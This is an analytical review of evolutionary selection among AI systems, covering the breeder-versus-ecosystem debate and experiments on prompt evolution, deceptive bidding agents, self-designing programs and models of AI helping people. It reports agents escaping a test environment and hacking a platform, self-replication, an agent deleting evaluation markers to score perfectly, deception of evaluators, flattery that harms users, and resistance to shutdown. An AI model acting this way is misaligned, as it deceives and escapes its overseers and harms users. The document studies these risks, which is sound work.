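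These cases show that competition doesn't inevitably make technology more dangerous. But airline passengers can die in a crash, so they have an obvious reason to pay for safety, whereas much of the harm an AI agent does may fall on people other than its users. If a vending company's agent forms a price cartel, the company makes more money and its customers pay higher prices. Companies that choose agents by profit will tend to keep such an agent unless the law makes the cartel expensive.

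Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has far more uses than a nuclear reactor, which makes it harder for regulators to list everything that could go wrong, and that developers don't fully understand how their systems work. But they note that breeders worked for centuries without knowing any genetics, although sometimes with bad results, such as poisonous potato varieties. Breeders who don't understand the mechanism can still choose by results, so their selection isn't blind.

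Whether market competition counts as breeding depends partly on how "breeding" is defined. Customers choose deliberately, but they choose for price, convenience and quality, and may know nothing about a system's other traits. Competition will favour safety to the extent that buyers can see it and want it, or that regulators and courts penalise sellers for unsafe systems.

### Evolvable AI

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the debate in the journal PNAS. Their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

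The paper distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which humans set the criteria for copying AI systems and control the copying, from an ecosystem scenario, in which AI systems spread according to their own success in an open environment. This closely matches Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral populations.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think AI development is moving towards the ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write new versions of them, and tests the results. Boudry objects in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that success still depends mainly on two sets of coding problems that people chose. That seems right, because people who set the tests are still acting as breeders, even if the program generates its own variants.

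AI systems could also adapt faster than animals because they can inherit acquired traits. A mouse that learns a maze doesn't pass that knowledge on in its genes, but developers can save what an AI system has learned and give it to every copy. A language model might also identify a function it lacks and find code for it elsewhere, which Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares to bacteria picking up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

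Boudry and Friederich argue that sharing traits between lineages weakens natural selection. Such sharing does make AI evolution less like that of lions. But bacteria also share genes between lineages, which helps antibiotic resistance spread, so a less typically Darwinian process can still be more dangerous.

*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports that the researchers want humans to keep complete, centralised control over copying. They argue that partial control selects for whatever escapes it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They also stress that an evolving system could be harmful long before it was as intelligent as a person, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates mammals.

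Open-weight models would make complete control hard, because anyone can download and modify them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard these models as closer to ecology than to husbandry, because so many users and competitors decide what spreads. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of independent breeders with different preferences. The comparison works as long as a person decides on each copy, but not if a program can copy itself onto computers whose owners never agreed to it.

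They also argue that animal breeding is a misleading precedent, because selecting for milk or fur did not make animals better at escaping, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system evade control. Boudry points out that chess programs have long surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. But chess programs can only play chess, while a general agent that can write software and understand its instructions has abilities that directly affect how hard it is to control. Boudry considers dogs the better precedent, since breeders selected them for obedience itself, and AI developers can try to do the same.

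### The exchange in July 2026

In a short PNAS commentary in July, Boudry argued that the danger of a Darwinian regime was less close than the April paper suggested. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong even while people control it, because people have to judge complex systems by their behaviour. Testing may miss rare failures. For example, if a system fails once in 10,000 uses, a tester who tries 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If people then use it a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

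In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have always judged animals by appearance and behaviour. That is true, but a hidden fault in a model is present in every copy of it, whereas a breeder who misses a fault in a dog has misjudged only one animal.

They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think it could give AI systems leverage over people, and eventually the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation. Boudry says language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate human text and their future spread doesn't depend on fooling anyone. But developers decide which models to keep partly by test results, so cheating on a test may help a model reach release if nobody notices. When developers do notice, they can select against it. This kind of domestication seems to work best on the behaviour that developers measure. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, did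 much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own test for exceeding permissions, but worse on an outside test for forbidden attacks.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, either without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability did not itself evolve, but it matters because it could let a system leave the breeder scenario. A commenter on Boudry's post makes a similar point about the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Escape would lead to natural selection only if the escaped systems left lasting copies that differed in how well they spread.

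All of them agree that such a population would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich had already warned that AI systems competing for computing power and money without supervision might come to resist being reprogrammed or switched off. They mention accidental release and deliberate misuse as possible causes. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of animals and plants that have gone feral, notes that domestication often makes organisms less able to thrive in the wild, though some return to it anyway. An escaped AI system would likewise start with the traits its developers gave it, and selection would then act on those traits.

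Boudry expects an arms race rather than a catastrophe. Computer viruses have not permanently defeated antivirus software, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But a parasite needs its host, whereas an AI system that could maintain its own computers would be more like a competitor, and competitors sometimes drive other species extinct. Boudry notes that humans drove several large animal species extinct, but replies that people would have well-behaved AI systems to help them. Whether that help would be enough depends on how good those systems are.

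The two sides are closer on policy than they seem from their argument. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but he rejects a general appeal to precaution, which he says has caused harm by delaying useful technologies such as nuclear power. Müller and colleagues, by contrast, think the possible collapse of society justifies acting on the worst case.

### Is pleasing people a harmless target?

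Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, agrees with Boudry and Friederich. Living things must keep obtaining energy and repairing themselves, so natural selection gave them drives to survive and compete. A language model answers other people's requests and does nothing to restore its power supply if it fails. Its users and developers select it for usefulness, which Heylighen suggests will favour a system that flatters people over one that tries to dominate them.

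Heylighen recognises that flattery can be dangerous, and describes people who became psychotic or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their thinking. These cases are a serious exception to the idea that users benefit when their choices determine which systems spread. Hendrycks had already observed that a product can spread merely by appearing useful. A chatbot that gains users by telling them what they want to hear, while harming their health, is selfish in Hendrycks's technical sense even though it doesn't want to dominate anyone.

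Boudry would say that the word "selfish" adds nothing here. People breed poodles to be fluffy because they like fluffy dogs, which is a simpler explanation than saying that poodle genes manipulate them into it. Similarly, if a company builds an addictive chatbot for profit, the company's motives explain the harm. This argument works when the company knows what it is selecting for. But if it just keeps the version that users rate highest, it may select for flattery without intending to, and the ratings then explain the flattery better than anyone's motives do.

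A system that is useful to one person can harm another. For example, a system selected to serve its owner might become very good at deceiving the owner's rivals. Heylighen gives good reasons to doubt that selection by users will make AI systems crave status as animals do, but weaker reasons to expect that it will make them treat everyone well.

### What is being selected?

With dogs, it is fairly clear what reproduces. With AI, people copy several different things, and each may face a different kind of selection.

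| What people copy | What decides which ones spread | What this may favour |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers a model learns in training | Developers' tests, and downloads of open models | High scores and low cost |
| Prompts and agent designs | Whether they worked last time | Anything that passes the check |
| Products | Customers' choices | Qualities that customers notice |
| Firms' AI-run routines | Profit and expansion | Routines that are easy to copy |

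Ending an individual conversation or running agent usually doesn't reduce the number of copies of its model, so selection on weights gives a running agent no general reason to preserve itself. A worker bee may die defending its hive because the hive passes on its genes. Similarly, an agent that shut down when asked might help its model spread by making customers trust it. Resistance to shutdown would need some other explanation, such as that it helped the agent finish a task, or that the agent was in an environment where running programs had to make their own copies.

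The unit could also include people. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in PNAS in 2025 that humans and AI might become a single evolutionary individual. Their opening, reproduced in Bownds's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), compares this to the origin of complex cells from two ancient microbes. They see early signs in people's growing dependence on AI and in AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025).

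*Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) describes three ways this could begin. AI that does not reproduce could change which people do well. AI lineages that reproduce could form partnerships with people. Or children could inherit AI systems that carry over what their parents' systems had learned. Only the last two could produce human-AI pairs that reproduce and undergo selection as units.

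Inheritance within families seems slow, since AI systems change many times in one human generation and few people keep the same one for long. Firms could change faster. They compete but don't normally have offspring. Rainey suggests that if an AI system stored a firm's routines and knowledge, people could copy the system into a new firm that resembled the old one. Competition would then favour the combinations of firm and AI system that reproduced best, and firms might keep the workers who followed the system's decisions most readily.

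In the ancient merger, one microbe became the cell's control centre and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, even though they created AI. Hochberg thinks such a change need not be threatening, because earlier mergers produced more complex and stable forms of life. But a merger can make the whole more stable and still leave one part without its independence. The proposal is speculative, and it is useful here mainly because it shows that people could lose control even if no AI system is selfish.

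### From definitions to measurements

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios until someone can measure it. They propose assessing whether an AI deployment has become evolvable, as well as testing what the model can do.

Measurements could settle much of the dispute. Researchers can measure how many copies of AI systems are made without a human decision, and whether escaped copies last long enough to make more. They can test whether deceptive or flattering systems gain users, and whether later versions inherit those traits. They can also plant known faults in AI systems and count how many the developers' tests catch. In the example above, whether rule-breaking spread depended on whether 3% or 10% of rule-breaking agents were caught.

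## What have models and experiments shown about selection among AI systems?

No one has yet counted how deployed AI systems are copied, so the evidence about selection among them comes mainly from small experiments and mathematical models. These can show what selection does under known conditions, but not what is happening outside the laboratory. One experiment is also relevant to whether selection favours intelligence at all.

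### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) had populations of 20 agents answer arithmetic problems for pay. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent in a population got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936).

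Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. There were two markets:

- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and writing was free.
- In the token market, wrong answers cost nothing, but the agent paid 1 unit for each token it wrote. A token is a word or part of a word.

The researchers removed any agent whose balance fell below zero. To replace it, they picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. The agents had no memory and never learned how the market paid, whether their answers were right, or that they could go bankrupt, so they couldn't plan for any of it.

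The table shows averages over ten runs of each market, and of a neutral condition without payments.

| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Token market | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral condition | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

An agent in the accuracy market had to be right 80% of the time to break even. One that was right 37% of the time lost 215 units a round and went bankrupt after about five rounds. In the token market, the average agent at first lost 209 units a round however many answers it got right, so it could last longer by writing less. But a model that works through a long multiplication step by step writes more and makes fewer mistakes. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The token market therefore favored wrong answers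 by favoring short ones, although it neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy directly. Prompts from the last rounds included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

The average agent in the last round of the token market still spent 160 units to earn 100. Its kind of prompt spread because it was heading for bankruptcy more slowly than its predecessors, and selection depends on relative fitness.

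Selection can therefore favour worse problem-solvers. The agents kept their ability, since the underlying model never changed and the prompts only stopped them from using it, but a customer who wanted correct answers would have been no better off for that. The accuracy market shows that selection can also favour better problem-solvers when mistakes are expensive enough.

### Separating selection from copying

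The neutral condition tested whether prompts would change without selection. In each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. Accuracy rose by 29 percentage points. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.039 before correction, 0.117 after), but ten runs are too few to rule out a real effect. The model may tend to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them, which would lead agents to show more of their working.

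If so, selection explains only part of the accuracy market's rise from 37% to 94% accuracy, though that market still ended significantly above the neutral condition. The evidence for selection is stronger in the token market, where accuracy fell even though copying alone seemed to raise it. In eight of the ten token runs, the whole final population also descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

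The Price equation, named after the geneticist George Price, separates the two influences:

change in a trait's average = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change from parent to copy

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term gives more weight to parents that leave more copies. Suppose half of a population are careful agents, which are right 60% of the time and leave 0.5 copies each. The other half are hasty agents, which are right 10% of the time and leave 1.5 copies each. Average accuracy is 35%. In the next generation three quarters of the agents are hasty, so the covariance term lowers the average by 12.5 points, to 22.5%. If rewriting the prompts also raises accuracy by 5 points, the total change is −7.5 points.

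The trait can also be fitness itself. If copies have exactly the same fitness as their parents, the last term is zero and the equation becomes a version of Fisher's fundamental theorem, after the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher:

change in average fitness = variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

In the example, the variance is 0.25 and the average is 1, so average fitness rises to 1.25. A variance is never negative, so in this version of the theorem selection alone never lowers average fitness. The theorem assumes that each type's fitness stays the same, so it doesn't cover the cases Sewall Wright recognised, where fitness depends on how common the types are. It also doesn't describe changes in accuracy, which falls in this example while fitness rises.

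### When AI systems design their successors

Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models evolution when copying is far from exact. Most genetic mutations are small and random, but an AI system that designs its successor might change almost everything at once. In the model, each program has fixed probabilities of producing various successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power people choose to give those successors.

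Average fitness does not have to rise in this model, because the last term of the Price equation can be large and negative. In the simplest example, each program designs one successor less fit than itself, and fitness falls towards zero. The number of immediate successors is also a poor guide to which lineage will dominate. If program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1.5 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2, B's lineage will eventually outnumber A's.

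| Generation | A's lineage | B's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 768 |

A program's long-run success depends on how good its descendants are at producing fit descendants of their own. Similarly, a type of virus with lower peak fitness can outcompete one with higher peak fitness if its mutants also do fairly well.

Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and the programs meet a condition called locking. Locking means that every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which is equally fit and makes only exact copies. Once a very fit program appears, its locked copies keep multiplying at the same rate, and slower lineages become a negligible share of the population.

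A fixed chance of producing an equally fit successor is not enough, because that successor may be much worse at designing its own successors. Locking is also not enough if fitness has no upper limit, because each program that sets a new fitness record can then vastly outnumber all the earlier locked copies while most of its own successors are useless.

Developers could come close to locking by keeping proven versions running alongside new ones. But the theorem also assumes that a program's fitness never changes. An exact copy of a program that was excellent at last year's tasks may be much less useful this year, just as Spiegelman's mutant RNA lost its advantage without the chemical.

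People may not be safe even when average fitness reaches its maximum, because one badly behaved program might cause a catastrophe while nearly all the others are close to the best possible.

### Does selection favour deception?

Harris then supposes that a program can earn computing power either by being capable or by deceiving the people who evaluate it. For example, capability might add at most 10 to a program's fitness and deception at most 3. If programs inherit the two traits independently and the locking conditions hold, average fitness approaches 13, which requires the maximum of both. Selection then produces programs that are very good at both their work and misleading their evaluators.

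This holds only if deception adds to fitness. If evaluators caught and penalised deceivers often enough, then by the same mathematics selection would favour as little deception as possible, as with the rule-breaking agents.

Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement to decide which programs are copied, which could remove the advantage of deceiving people. He acknowledges that programs might still cheat on the tests. Lo and Zhao describe an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine that got a perfect score by removing the markers the evaluation used to detect made-up tool use. Objective tests seem most useful for tasks where a right answer is easy to check and hard to fake.

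In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six models for deception, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two agents bid for a contract, and each had a private profile of its real abilities, costs and limits. GPT-4o acted as both the client, which saw only what the bidders said, and an auditor, which compared their claims with the profiles. After one session, an agent reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions.

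When the instructions did not mention deception, win rates rose from 2–10% before the rewrite to 20–48% after it. The share of an agent's turns containing a deceptive claim also rose in all six models, for example from 64% to 78% in GPT-5.

Ying and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that deception is evolutionarily stable, meaning that rarer strategies can't displace it once it is common. Before the rewrite, the agents had already deceived the client in 84% to 94% of sessions and rarely won, so deception alone can't have been enough to win. They may simply have become more persuasive. Agents that the researchers steered towards honesty could also win, and Gemini won every bid. But even these agents made deceptive claims in around 40% of their turns, so this was not a good test of honest bidding.

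The better evidence that deception gives an advantage comes from tests in which agents applied a strategy learned in one scenario to nine new ones. Gemini and Qwen won every time with deceptive strategies, while Qwen won 67% of the time with its honesty-guided strategy. This makes sense, because an agent can exaggerate in any bid, whereas an honest pitch depends on having strengths that fit the particular contract.

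Strictly speaking, this experiment shows learning rather than selection, since no agent was replaced by copies of a more successful one. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats changes during one model's training as development, and selection as a process among whole trained models that people copy, modify or abandon. Selection could still follow such learning if a company copied the winning instructions to its other agents.

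### Helping people as insurance

An AI lineage can also gain by helping people, but only if its competitors don't benefit equally. If one lineage makes people richer and they buy more computers for every AI system, the lineages that did nothing benefit just as much without using any resources to help.

Lo and Zhao, in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, suggest that helping people could work as insurance for AI systems. Copies of a model share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can stop all of them at once. If people then restore mainly the copies that have helped them, a lineage that helps is more likely to survive. Their theoretical model builds on Brennan and Lo's account of nesting animals, in which a type that mixes its nesting choices survives weather that kills its rivals.

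Suppose that in a normal generation, an unhelpful copy leaves 1.5 copies and a helpful one leaves 1.35, because helping uses a tenth of its resources. In one generation out of 20, all the copies fail together, and people restore every helpful copy and no others.

| Share of copies that help | Growth over 19 normal generations and one failure |
|---|---|
| 0% | × 0 |
| 10% | × 183 |
| 50% | × 418 |
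| 100% | × 300 |

The lineage in which half the copies help grows fastest. More generally, when restoration is the only thing people offer in return, the share of helpful copies that selection favours is

p ÷ c − (1 − p) × (1 − s + h) ÷ (2s − 1)

- p is the chance of a shared failure in each generation.
- c is the fraction of its resources that a copy gives up by helping.
- s is people's accuracy, which must be above 0.5. They restore a helpful copy with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s.
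- h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of what people can restore.

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. Helping becomes less valuable if people often restore the wrong copies or if the lineage can recover by itself. With c at 0.1, the formula gives these limits:

| | Failure in 1 generation in 20 | Failure in 1 generation in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest helpful share | 50% | 20% |
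| Accuracy people must exceed, if the lineage can't restore itself | 74% | 86% |
| Self-restoration at which helping disappears, if people are perfectly accurate | 53% of human capacity | 20% of human capacity |

So helping can disappear well before AI systems can repair themselves as well as people can repair them. Relying on people would become less worthwhile if a lineage invested in its own repair, or if the AI population grew so large that human engineers could restore only a small part of it.

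The mixed strategy works only if copies of one lineage act independently. If they all acted alike, either every copy would help or none would. With a failure in one generation in 20 and perfect accuracy, they would all stop helping once self-restoration reached about 16% of human capacity. Copies with the same weights and instructions probably behave alike in many situations, so the change could be more sudden than the formula predicts.

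People can also reward helpful copies in normal times. If the extra reward makes up for what a copy loses by helping, selection favours helping in every copy, whether or not failures are common. This seems closer to the present AI industry, where systems get more computing power when they are useful to customers.

### Enough help, and strong enough penalties

Some help from AI systems may not be enough to sustain human population growth. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity increases this growth, unhelpful activity reduces it, and both effects grow with the number of AI systems. They ran 1,000 simulations that differed only in when failures occurred. In 52% of them, the helpful share rose within ten human generations above the level needed for lasting human growth. Early failures improved people's chances by slowing the growth of AI while the human population was still increasing,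 along with the capacity to restore helpful systems.

They also model natural selection among people, some of whom check which AI systems are helpful while others benefit without checking. If everyone benefits equally, those who check leave fewer descendants and eventually disappear. Natural selection among people is the least realistic part of the model, because people can change their behaviour within a lifetime, and a government can pay inspectors from taxes without waiting for checking to spread through the population.

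The results about penalties are more useful. In one example, helping reduces a system's copies by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping human control by 20%. Evaluators misjudge 10% of the systems that neither pretend nor escape. Any system they judge unhelpful loses a further fraction of its copies.

| Penalty | Helpful | Unhelpful | Pretending | Escaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.89 | **0.91** | 0.85 | 0.80 |
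| 30% | **0.87** | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.19 | **0.85** | 0.80 |

The figures are relative to an unhelpful system that escapes the penalty, and the highest in each row is in bold. Unhelpful systems do best when the penalty is weak, and pretenders do best when it is very strong. This is because evaluators sometimes penalise genuinely helpful systems by mistake, which makes a strong penalty worse for them than for successful pretenders. In this example, helpful systems do best only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%.

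The upper limit depends heavily on the evaluators' accuracy. If they misjudged 5% of systems instead of 10%, helpful systems would beat pretenders even with a penalty of 100%. Better evaluation would therefore be safer than harsher punishment. However, the model assumes that pretenders always fool the evaluators, which good evaluation might also prevent.

### Faster adaptation, sometimes in the wrong direction

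How quickly a population changes depends on whether selection is its only means of changing. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao compare three ways a population can adjust after its environment changes. In their example, the best probability of choosing one of two actions rises from 40% to 60%, and only one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour. They count the generations each way takes to eliminate 99% of the growth lost through poor behaviour.

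| Way of adapting | Average number of generations |
|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, with offspring inheriting what parents learned | 22 |
| The same, with one trial variant per generation | 6.2 |
| The same, with ten trial variants per generation | 3.9 |

Selection alone is slow because the rare type must first become common, whereas learning improves the rest of the population in the meantime. In this example, inherited learning closes 10% of the remaining gap in each generation. If it closed less than about 8%, selection alone would be faster in the long run. The size of the speed-up depends partly on the example's assumption that learning and trial variants always move towards their target.

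That target may be wrong. Suppose the evaluator rewards agents for choosing the action 80% of the time when 60% would be best. Trying more variants then brings agents to 80% sooner, and their scores improve while their actual performance settles below what it would be at 60%. Selection can eventually correct this if it acts on actual results and some lineage has kept the right behaviour. But the correction is slow when the wrong target is close to the right one, because the better lineage has only a small advantage.

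### How far do the results carry over?

The studies differ in what changes, what decides which versions spread, and what they leave out.

| | What changes | What decides which versions spread | Important simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompts | Profit | One model and one kind of task |
| Harris | Whole programs | Computing power allotted by people | Lineages never borrow from one another |
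| Lo and Zhao on coexistence | How often copies help people | Resources, shared failures and human support | Copies act independently |
| Lo and Zhao on adaptation | How often individuals choose an action | Success in a changed environment | Learning always moves towards its target |
| Ying and colleagues | An agent's own instructions | Nothing, since each agent only revises itself | The client can't check claims |

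The studies all show that selecting for one trait can produce another. The token market favoured brevity and produced wrong answers, and an evaluator who rewards apparent usefulness can get deception. Most of the cases are closer to breeding than to natural selection, and they support Müller and colleagues' point that breeding can go wrong even while people control it. In these cases it goes wrong because the selection criterion is poor.

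Harris seems to disagree with Lo and Zhao about human judgement. Harris would like to replace it with objective tests, while Lo and Zhao need it to decide which systems to restore. But in both cases the danger is that AI systems can fool the people judging them. Objective tests could help people decide which systems deserve support, at least for the kinds of help that tests can measure.

Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment probably carries over best to real markets, because companies try different prompts, pay for tokens, and drop agents that lose money. But real customers often notice wrong answers. If the market had charged for both tokens and mistakes, the careful agents from the accuracy market would have done better than the brief ones from the token market whenever a mistake cost more than about 337 units. Selection for cheap, poor work is therefore most likely where mistakes are hard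 to notice, as in summaries of documents that nobody else reads, and less likely in programming, where tests can catch many errors.

Ying and colleagues' result also applies mainly where buyers can't check the quality of the work. A real client could ask for references, refuse to pay for poor work, or warn others. Harris's model is further from current practice because, besides deciding how much computing power each design gets, developers choose and modify the designs and borrow ideas across lineages. The model would become more relevant if AI systems designed their successors with little human involvement.

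Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and the quantities in them are hard to estimate. Their point that AI systems must remain dependent on people who can recognise helpful behaviour is more robust than the numbers. At present, developers repair most failures and decide which models to keep. This should favour systems useful to them and their customers. But a system may affect people other than those who restore it, as when a vending agent forms a price cartel.
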